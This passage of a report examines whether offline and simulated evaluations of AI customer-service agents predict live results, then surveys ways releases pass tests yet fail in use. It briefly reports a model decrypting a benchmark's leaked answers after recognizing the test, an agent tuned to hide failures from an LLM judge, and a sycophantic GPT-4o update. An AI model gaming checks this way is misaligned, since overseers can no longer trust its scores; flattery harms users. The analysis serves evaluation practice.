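Alcobaça and colleagues report that simulation made Nubank's development cycle 4.8 times faster. The team produced ten versions of its Card Delivery agent in 212 days, or one every 21.2 days. It then used simulation to develop five versions of the broader Card Management agent in 22 days, or one every 4.4 days.

The two counts measure different things. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nubank deployed ten variants of the Card Delivery agent, each starting with 1% of traffic. (Elsewhere the paper mentions 11, perhaps counting the original.) The five Card Management versions were candidates the team compared in simulation, and the paper reports a live test of only the last. Counting only live versions, the team produced one in 22 days, about the same pace as before.

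The second agent also had a head start. Its first version reused Card Delivery's prompts and tools, and the team had already spent months learning how to build and grade such an agent. It also used GPT-5.2, the same model as the latest Card Delivery version. The 22 days are calendar days rather than hours of work, and it is unclear from the paper whether they include setting up the simulator.

Simulation did let Nubank reject candidates without a live test. Three of the four revisions made more unnecessary transfers to human staff in simulation than the first version did, and the last made fewer. Nubank later screened 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with each batch of 100 taking less than ten minutes on average. At $0.25 each, 16,000 conversations would cost $4,000. Trying all 29 configurations on customers would have taken far longer and exposed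 many people to the weaker ones. The evidence supports the claim that simulation let Nubank try more candidates per live test, but the 4.8 figure doesn't measure how much faster improvements reached customers.

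## Testing whether the score predicts production results

Rejecting a candidate version in simulation helps only if real customers would also have been worse off with it. A firm can check this by comparing its offline scores, which come from evaluations without real customers, with the same versions' results in production. Psychologists say a measurement has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome outside the test. The earlier checks can't establish this, because a judge's grades may match those of a bank's analysts on every conversation and still measure things that make little difference to customers.

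### Comparing offline scores with live results

The firm needs several versions of the agent that it has both scored offline and released. It should score them all with the same tasks, simulated users and judges. It should do this before release, because anyone who knows the live results can adjust the evaluation until its scores match them. It should then run each version in a live A/B test against the version already in use. An A/B test is better than comparing one month with the next, because monthly results also reflect changes in customers' problems, such as a postal strike that delays thousands of bank cards.

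The firm can then compare three things:

- The order of the versions. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs.
- The size of the differences. Pearson's r measures how closely offline and live scores follow a straight line. The slope of the line shows how much live improvement to expect from one point of offline improvement.
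- The decisions that would have followed. An evaluation can rank most versions correctly and still approve the one that harms customers.

For decisions, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a method they used at Meta. They call a candidate better than its control if the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero, worse if it is all below zero, and unclear otherwise. They do this once with the offline scores and once with the live results. An offline call of "better" or "worse" is correct if the live result agrees, unconfirmed if the live result is unclear, and in the wrong direction if the live result is the opposite. The summary measure is:

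F1 = 2 × correct calls / (offline calls + clear live results)

F1 penalizes an unconfirmed call as much as a wrong-direction one, so a firm should also report the wrong-direction calls separately.

With only a few versions, an evaluation with no predictive value can seem to predict production results by chance. Four versions have 24 possible orders, and random scores would put at least five of the six pairs of versions in the right order one time in six. Pearson's r has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant with four versions, but only 0.63 with ten.

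The test is also weaker if the firm releases only the versions that passed. Suppose offline and live scores correlate at 0.7 across all candidates, and the firm releases the half with the better offline scores. If the scores follow normal distributions, the correlation among the released versions would be only about 0.5. The firm would also never learn about good candidates it rejected by mistake, unless it gave a few rejected versions to a small share of customers. This would find some of the good candidates, but it is suitable only for versions rejected for a harmless fault, such as wordy answers, and not for a fault like issuing wrong refunds.

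### Nubank's first study

Gupta and colleagues compared offline results with two live measures for successive versions of Nubank's Card Delivery agent. The self-service rate is the share of sessions that customers finish with the agent without asking for human support. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) is based on a survey right after the conversation, in which customers rate whether they would recommend the service. It is the percentage who give high ratings (promoters) minus the percentage who give low ones (detractors), so it ranges from −100 to 100.

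Versions that failed the judges' criteria less often tended to have higher tNPS and self-service rates. The two best versions, V8 and V10, had failure rates 20 to 25 points below the original's, and tNPS was 37 points higher. V6 barely improved offline, and its tNPS hardly changed. The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient.

The paper's figure labels the versions V0 to V10, so there were probably one original and ten successors, each compared with the original. That would explain why the text gives the number of variants as both 10 and 11.

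The paper is less clear about whether the offline scores came from real or simulated conversations. Its abstract refers to "offline simulation metrics", but its description of the method allows for "real and/or simulated conversations". Nubank's second paper uses the development of Card Delivery as its example of work without simulated users, so most of the scores probably came from real conversations. If so, the study shows that the judges' grades correlate with customer satisfaction, but not that a simulator can predict either.

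Even this result comes from a fairly easy test. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a delivery and reissue a card. Almost any sensible evaluation would detect that difference. The agent also improved over time on both kinds of measure, which produces a correlation even if the judges can't distinguish one version from the next. And Nubank used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising variants, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them.

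The paper also reports live results for five agents built with the same process:

| Agent, from smallest gap with human experts to largest | Change in self-service rate (points) | Change in tNPS | Agent's tNPS minus human experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product explainer | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
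| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |

All five agents improved on tNPS, which is good evidence that the team builds better agents than the ones it replaces. But the size of an agent's offline improvement was a poor predictor of the size of its live improvement. The debt agent's failure rate fell by 3.5 points while its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures fell by 15 points on one criterion and 11 on another, and its tNPS rose by 4.5. A firm therefore can't assume that the relation between offline and live improvement in one agent will hold for another.

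Gupta and colleagues attribute the product explainer's lower self-service rate to temporary failures in requests to the language model. An offline evaluation that retries failed requests, or leaves them out of the score, would miss this problem.

### Nubank's second study

Alcobaça and colleagues tested simulation more directly. They took four released versions of Card Delivery and compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each. The simulated conversations came from Snowglobe, a commercial simulator made by Guardrails AI. The team also built a simple simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and a second copy of the model made up the tool results. The same judges graded all the conversations on five criteria. These are the average failure rates:

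| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| V2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| V3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| V4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Judges' scores on Snowglobe's simulated conversations correlate with judges' scores on real ones (Pearson's r = 0.74, Kendall's τ = 0.67). These correlations test whether simulated conversations can replace real ones, but neither involves tNPS or the self-service rate. If the judges grade the wrong things, they will do so in both sets, and the correlations won't reveal it.

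With four versions, a correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence. The two-sided p-value is 0.26, and an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.99. A correlation of this size would be statistically significant only with at least eight versions. A τ of 0.67 means that five of the six pairs of versions are in the right order, and random scores would do at least as well one time in six.

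Ranking the versions from newest to oldest requires no simulator and also puts five of the six pairs in the right order. The version number correlates more strongly with the real failure rate (0.86, ignoring the sign) than Snowglobe's scores do.

Always choosing the newer version would have meant approving V2, which was worse than V1. Snowglobe correctly scored V2 below V1, V3 above V2, and V4 above V3. Guessing would get all three comparisons right one time in eight, so this is only slight evidence in Snowglobe's favor.

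The sizes of the differences were much less accurate. V2's failure rate was 2.9 points higher than V1's in real conversations and 22.5 points higher in Snowglobe's. V4's was 11.1 points lower than V1's in real conversations but only 2.8 points lower in Snowglobe's. A firm that relied on Snowglobe's conversations and required a five-point improvement would have rejected V4 as a replacement for V1.

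Alcobaça and colleagues also resampled the conversations 10,000 times, and Snowglobe ranked V4 best in 97% of the samples, so 250 conversations were enough to make its top choice stable. The resampling doesn't show whether Snowglobe would rank a fifth version correctly, because evidence for that depends on the number of versions tested.

The test conditions were also more favorable than in ordinary use. The team had 8,000 real conversations with the agent and used half of them to configure the simulators before testing on the other half. If the first half came from the same four versions being tested, the simulators could reflect how customers had behaved with those versions. A firm has no such conversations for a candidate it has never released.

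#### The simple simulator

The simple simulator ranked V4 worst, although V4 was the best version in production. A firm relying on the simulator would have kept V3 and rejected V4. More simulated conversations would not have helped, since V4 did not rank first in any of the 10,000 resamples.

This is the most useful finding in the study, because many firms would build something like the simple simulator. That simulator used a strong model with high reasoning effort, and it received the same kinds of background information and the same mix of customer problems as Snowglobe. However, it did not plan which situations and styles of conversation to cover, and it had no separate component to keep tool results consistent between calls. Inconsistent tool results might have hurt V4 more than the earlier versions because V4 had new tools for looking up and changing customer addresses, but the study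 did not test this explanation.

Checking how realistic the text looked would not have revealed the problem. The team converted whole conversations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far the simulated conversations were from the real ones. For every version, the simple simulator's conversations were closer to the real Card Delivery conversations than a sample of real conversations on other topics was, and for one version they were also closer than Snowglobe's.

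Two of the paper's authors work at Guardrails AI, which benefits if Snowglobe beats a simple homemade simulator, so the team had little commercial reason to make the homemade one as good as possible. The paper includes its prompts, so other researchers can try to improve it. For now, the result shows that one plausible simulator can badly mislead a firm, but it doesn't show that a firm has to buy a commercial one.

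#### How the simulated customers differed

Snowglobe's simulated customers wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. The median number of customer messages was six in simulated conversations and three in real ones. Nearly a quarter of real customers sent only one message, while a quarter of simulated conversations reached the limit of eight.

Seven specialists at Nubank tried to tell apart 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with V4. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They saw only the text, not the tool calls.

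The studies of simulated users found that customers who explain themselves at length make the agent's job easier in some ways. An agent that misreads four-word messages would fail in fewer conversations in this simulation than in production. Snowglobe may still be useful for ranking versions, but these differences are a good reason not to treat its failure rate as an estimate of the production rate.

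### What the live tests establish

Nubank also ran two live A/B tests of changes that it had screened with Snowglobe. The first compared a new agent, Card Management, with Card Delivery. The second replaced the model inside Card Management, GPT-5.2, with the open model Qwen3.5-122B. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Change | Self-service rate (points) | tNPS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) |
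| New model | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) |

These are large improvements, and random assignment makes it likely that the changes caused them. But neither test shows how much simulation contributed.

Card Management can handle a wider range of requests than Card Delivery, so some customers may have been happier simply because the new agent could do what they wanted. To measure how much simulation contributed, Nubank would have needed a live test of the first version of Card Management against the fifth, which the team had revised using simulated conversations. It compared those two only in simulation, where the share of conversations with an unnecessary transfer to staff fell from 22.4% to 16.0%. The published percentages are consistent with 250 conversations per version. With that many, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −0.5 to 13 percentage points,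 so even this gain could be due to chance.

The first study's results for Card Management, +38.3 tNPS and +4.8 points of self-service, are so similar to the second's that both papers may describe the same launch. Counting them as two independent successes would be a mistake.

In the second test, the team changed both the model and the prompt, and the slowest replies also became 25% faster. Any of these changes could have raised the self-service rate. tNPS did not change significantly, but satisfaction may still have fallen, since the interval allows for a drop of up to four points.

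#### The model that failed an offline criterion

Before the second live test, Nubank screened 29 configurations in simulation. These are the failure rates for the incumbent and the model it chose, with reasoning turned on:

| Criterion | GPT-5.2 (incumbent) | Qwen3.5-122B (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the customer's details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the required information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
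| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Average | 17.2% | 20.9% |

A rule based on the average would have rejected the model that Nubank's team chose, and so would a rule that no criterion may get much worse. The team decided that the problem with retrieving information was fixable and revised the prompt. The paper reports that the revision reduced the failures but does not give the new rate.

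The live success therefore can't validate the offline scores. Customers used a different version from the one in the table, and the scores alone would not have led the team to choose it. The case does support using simulation to find faults, because the team learned exactly what was wrong with a promising model before any customer used it.

The rise in the self-service rate doesn't mean that the criterion was unimportant. The revised prompt may have fixed the problem, or some failures may have remained that the live measures missed. If an agent tells a customer that a card will arrive on Thursday without looking up the delivery, the customer may thank it and leave. By the time the customer discovers the mistake on Friday, the session has already counted toward self-service and may even have received a high rating.

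### Weaknesses of the live measures

The self-service rate can rise because more customers give up. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, the agent solves the problems of 700, 200 ask for a person, and 100 leave without help. If the firm counts every session without a request for a person as self-service, the rate is 80%. A new version makes it harder to reach a person, so 100 of the 200 who would have asked leave instead. The rate rises to 90%, although the agent still solves only 700 problems.

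Nubank's definition requires that the customer completed the case, so it would exclude customers who gave up, if the company can identify them. That is hard to do from a chat log, because satisfied and frustrated customers may both stop typing.

The survey is also limited because customers choose whether to answer. Alcobaça and colleagues report sample sizes of 27,800 for self-service and 2,000 for tNPS in the first live test, and 8,400 and 2,300 in the second. If these are sessions and survey answers, about 7% of sessions produced an answer in the first test and 27% in the second. Customers who left in frustration may be less likely to answer, so tNPS could stay the same even if more of them gave up.

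A firm can also raise an agent's tNPS by giving it easier customers. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent that immediately transfers difficult cases will score better on tNPS and worse on self-service. Nubank measures tNPS separately for the agent and for human staff, so the ratings of transferred customers count toward the staff. Suppose 80 of 100 customers have easy problems and give the agent a tNPS of 70, while the other 20 have hard problems and give it −40. The agent's overall tNPS is 48. If it transfers all 20 at once, its tNPS rises to 70, even though it serves no customer better. Transfers also make the agent look better in the comparison with human experts, who receive the cases it couldn't solve.

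For these reasons, a firm should report self-service and tNPS together and add measures that are harder to raise by accident:

- the share of customers who contact the firm again about the same problem, for example within seven days;
- the share of sessions that end without either a solution or a transfer;
- satisfaction among all customers who started with the agent, including those it transferred;
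- the share of a random sample of sessions in which the company's records show that the agent did what it promised.

The waiting period should fit the task. A week is enough to find out whether a refund arrived, but a replacement card may take longer.

### Comparisons at other firms

Meta has published the largest comparison. Li and colleagues wanted to predict engagement with an AI assistant. They had each candidate answer the same 4,832 conversation excerpts, and a classifier estimated from each answer how likely the user was to return within six hours. They then adjusted the score using three other pieces of information available before release. One was whether the candidate's model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the control's. They fixed the formula before running eight experiments, which provided 113 comparisons between a candidate and its control:

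| Comparisons | Score | Offline calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Adjusted | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 with models from different tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 with models from different tiers | Adjusted | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 with models from the same tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
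| 78 with models from the same tier | Adjusted | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The classifier was moderately useful when both models came from the same tier and almost always backwards when they came from different tiers. The adjustment corrected this mainly by using the models' tiers, which the team knew without any evaluation. A firm that has validated its score on prompt changes therefore can't assume the score will work for model changes, and needs to test the two separately.

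The result for models from the same tier is more relevant to most releases. In those comparisons, the adjusted score identified 25 of the 33 clear live differences. None of the 42 differences it predicted was in the wrong direction, but 17 were unconfirmed. Li and colleagues use the score to choose which candidates to test live, and they base the launch decision on live experiments and human review.

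They also checked five other offline evaluators that Meta was using, including language-model judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons, these evaluators had F1 scores between 0% and 46.7%, compared with 72.4% for the adjusted score. Some may have served other purposes, but all five would have predicted engagement poorly. Engagement is also a doubtful goal for a customer-service agent, because a customer who comes back within six hours about the same refund probably didn't get it the first time.

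#### A mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI tested how much the choice of simulator matters for evaluating Ash, its mental-health chatbot (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025, *DIAL*). The team ran 14 versions of Ash with several simulated users and measured the share of the chatbot's messages that contained a problem. The correlation between this share and the rate in real conversations was 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user and 0.82 with the best simulator, which the team had trained on real conversations and then refined to be hard to distinguish from real users. With 14 versions, the higher correlation is very unlikely to be chance, although picking the best of several simulators tends to overstate it somewhat.

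As at Nubank, both rates came from the same judge, so any shared grading errors could increase the correlation. When a person checked 100 real sessions, they agreed with only 45% of the problems this judge reported.

The team then used simulation to reproduce a live A/B test of a training method that was supposed to reduce problems. It applied the method to three chatbots:

| Chatbot's model | Problem rate in simulation, before and after | Problem rate with real users, before and after |
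|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.65% → 3.25% (p = 0.005) | 2.71% → 3.56% (p = 0.001) |
| Llama | 2.42% → 2.87% (p = 0.026) | 2.32% → 2.64% (p = 0.178) |
| GPT | 1.78% → 2.13% (p = 0.044) | 1.54% → 1.42% (p = 0.511) |

The paper describes the direction of change as consistent for all three models, but the GPT chatbot's rate rose in simulation and fell slightly with real users. By Meta's method, one of the simulation's predictions was correct and two were unconfirmed. The correct one would have warned the firm against the new Qwen version. But the team used a less refined simulator for this test, and its correlation across the 14 versions was only 0.53.

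#### A null result at Amazon

Amazon's test was further from customer service, but it shows why simple comparisons are necessary. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) had a language model imitate real customers and predict whether they would click on marketing banners. Across 67 past A/B comparisons, with 1,000 simulated customers for each, the simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time.

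Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulation's 70% score is not clear evidence that it can predict the direction of an effect at all. Always predicting that the new banner would do better was right 57% of the time, and the live experiments were so noisy that repeating one would give the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulation also tended to predict positive effects, which helped its score because most of the real effects were positive. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation matched the live decision 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

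The predicted effects were also several times too large. Correcting the simulation with customers' earlier behavior reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the experiments. The corrected effects are much more realistic in size, but that is of little use to a firm that can't tell whether an effect is good or bad.

#### Which criteria predict the outcome

An average of several criteria can predict results less well than some of those criteria do alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, had an LLM judge grade 60 sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform. The salespeople were all human, and 25 of the conversations had led to a purchase. How well the salesperson found out what the customer needed correlated with sales at 0.37, and good pacing at 0.35. Remembering earlier parts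 of the conversation had almost no correlation (0.02). The plain average of all seven criteria correlated at only 0.27.

Giving more weight to pacing and none to memory raised the correlation to 0.35. The researchers chose the weights using the same 60 conversations, so a firm that chose weights this way would need new conversations to check whether the improvement was real.

Their pilot study mixed five human conversations with AI ones, and higher scores appeared to go with fewer sales. The AI had scored well but sold nothing, while the researchers had chosen human conversations that ended in a sale. The pattern largely disappeared when they looked only at human salespeople. A firm that pools very different agents in one comparison can get a similarly misleading correlation, whether positive or negative.

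*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes business strategies rather than talking to customers. It reports that a judge's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.74 with live A/B test results, while the judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.67.

Other published evidence is thinner. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, reports that it cut false statements by its support chatbot by 90% in simulation and that the improvement carried over into production. This is encouraging, but it is only one change. Lorica (2026) cautions in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that most published results on agents come from vendors or from the companies that use them. A company has little reason to publish a comparison in which its own evaluation failed, so the typical unpublished evaluation probably predicts production results less well than the published ones.

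## How a release can pass its tests and still fail in use

An evaluation that has predicted live results for ten versions of an agent can still pass an eleventh that fails in live use, because the eleventh may fail in a new way. The best-documented cases come from coding agents and from model developers, but a refund agent could fail for the same reasons.

### Success criteria that are too narrow

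SWE-bench Verified counts a coding agent as successful if its patch, a proposed change to the code, passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, developers submit a patch as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, must also accept it, or "merge it into main". *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how much difference this requirement makes.

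METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 reported problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests rejected good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can be too strict because developers write them to check one specific change. However, METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems.

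The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of them, so their standards were partly a matter of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The agents' success rate was on average 35 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. These gaps imply that the maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human ones.

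METR gives the 24-point gap a standard error of 2.7 points, but that figure doesn't include uncertainty in the human baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its true value could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Across that range the gap would still be large, at roughly 16 to 29 points.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests, and more had poor code quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

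Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model in the study, so the 24-point figure may be out of date for current agents. The trend among the five models is too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5. Each agent also had only one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the agents can do.

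A firm can find failures that its tests miss by having the people who would deal with the consequences review some of the runs that passed. In a refund for a broken blender, a warehouse manager might notice that the agent refunded the right amount but told the customer to throw the blender away, when the firm needed it back. If a fifth of the passes are unacceptable, a random sample of 14 passes has about a 95% chance of including at least one unacceptable run. Including cases handled by human staff, as METR did, shows how strict the reviewers are.

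### A quality that nobody measured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI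 weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could tell that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same information as the training. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's A/B tests also measure those ratings, along with which answers users prefer and how much they use the product. If people like flattery, it will raise both the training signal and the test result. A firm would have the same problem if it tuned a refund agent to raise tNPS and then used tNPS to judge the new version, because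 the agent might score very well by promising every customer a goodwill credit.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem by weakening the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the combined effect.

The testers' unease was the best warning available, and a firm can turn that kind of unease into a test. The testers could write 50 messages in which the user is wrong or wants approval for a bad plan, then count how often each version agrees. If the current version agreed 20% of the time and the new one 50%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates were about the same, the testers were probably reacting to something else, such as a change in style.

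OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release evaluations. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with behavior or personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is people's judgment.

### Faults outside the test

The agent that customers use can also differ from the one the firm tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse in August and September 2025.

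The first problem began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spread work across its servers made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

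The second fault, a configuration error, occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's TPU chips, sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

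Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task correctly. Anthropic also relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

The fault would have been hard to detect in a larger evaluation too. Suppose a firm runs 200 tasks eight times each on its production system while a fault affects 0.8% of runs. Only about 13 of the 1,600 runs would be affected, so even if all of them failed, the score would fall by less than a point. If the fault affected 16% of runs, or 256, and cut their success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall score would fall by only 3.2 points, which could easily go unnoticed in an evaluation of that size. But if the firm recorded which type of server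 handled each run and compared success rates between the two types, it would find a difference of 20 points, or about six standard errors.

An evaluation on a separate test system would miss the fault. In response, Anthropic plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It could also have noticed the problem sooner from complaints, which spiked on August 29, the day of the server change, but it did not immediately connect the spike to the change.

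#### A bug that needed an hour's pause

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more problems, this time caused by product changes in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its evaluations had correctly shown that this would make performance slightly weaker and waits much shorter. But users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. It had misjudged how much users cared about quality and speed, which the evaluations did not measure.

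The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once to save computation, but it kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude continued working, but increasingly without a record of why it had done things, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

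Most automated tests of a customer-service agent would miss a bug that makes it lose a request during a long pause, because a simulated customer answers within seconds. A real customer might ask for a refund, go to look for the order number and come back after lunch. A tester can cover this by moving the system's clock forward between two messages, then checking whether the agent can still continue with the request.

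Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact public version of Claude Code. That would help them find bugs that internal experiments hide, though staff may still use the product differently from customers.

### Fitting the agent to the test

The third change in 2026 was an instruction to make Claude less wordy, which limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. While investigating users' complaints, the team removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

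A firm that uses the same set of tests to choose among many versions of an agent can easily end up with one that suits those tests in particular, even if nobody intends it. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone adjusted the wording to suit the first set of evaluations.

#### The best of 20 equal candidates

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a refund agent's instructions, and none of them changes its true success rate of 80%. The team runs each version once on the same 50 tasks. With the variances assumed earlier, each score has a standard error of 4.5 points on those tasks. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 88%, eight points above its true rate. If the team runs it again, the score will probably fall back to around 80%. More runs reduce the problem:

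| Tasks and runs per task | Standard error (points) | Average excess in the best of 20 scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 200 tasks, 8 runs | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Even with unlimited runs of each task, the winner's score would still be somewhat inflated. Two versions may do equally well across all customers but differ on individual tasks, so one wins partly because it happens to suit these 50 tasks. If the versions' success rates correlate at 0.9 across tasks, this effect alone raises the winner's score about two points above what it would get on new tasks.

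In practice, some versions are better than others, but most of the top-scoring version's lead can be luck. Suppose the true success rates vary with a standard deviation of two points. If each version is run once on 50 tasks, the top-scoring version would score about nine points above the average version, but its true success rate would be only about 1.5 points higher.

The warning sign is that the selected version scores lower on new tasks than on the tasks used to select it. To detect this, a firm needs to set aside some tasks that nobody uses during development, then run only the selected version and the current one on them. If the team reuses those tasks after each revision, they no longer provide an independent check.

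#### Tuning against one judge or simulated user

A team that revises an agent until a judge approves may only be teaching the agent to hide its failures. Take the judge from the earlier example, which catches 65% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. An agent that truly fails 12% of the time has a measured failure rate of 16.6%. Now suppose a new instruction makes the agent state confidently that it has checked everything. The agent fails just as often, but the judge now catches only half as many of its failures. The measured rate becomes:

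0.12 × 0.325 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.127, or 12.7%

The score improves by 3.9 points although the agent is no better. Reducing actual failures from 12% to 8% would have improved it by only 2.2 points, so a team choosing by score would pick an instruction that improves the score through judging errors over one that achieved that reduction.

A second judge may reveal the problem, but judges often make the same errors, so new human labels on the final version are a safer check. If the original judge's sensitivity has dropped since the last audit, the apparent improvement may not be real.

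Tuning an agent against one simulated user is risky because simulated users tend to volunteer information. A team may find that the score does not drop when it deletes the instruction to ask which bank account to use. The agent will then do badly with a real customer who types only "add 100". Testing the final version with a few people, or with a simulator that the team did not use for tuning, would reveal this problem.

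#### Leaked tasks

An agent can also score well by finding a test's answers instead of solving its problems. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked online through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a model may come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

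A firm's private test tasks are less exposed than public ones, but they can leak inside the company. An engineer might paste a failed task into the agent's instructions as an example of what to do. Someone might store the answer key in a knowledge base that the agent can search, or include old test transcripts in a new model's training data.

Searching the trajectories for phrases from the answer key will catch some direct leaks. To look for others, the firm can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and compare the agent's scores on the old and new tasks, though this will reveal only leaks that raise scores a lot. With 50 old tasks and 50 new ones, each run ten times, the difference has a standard error of about five points, so the agent would have to score roughly ten points lower on the new tasks before the firm could be confident of a leak.

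### Agents that recognize a test

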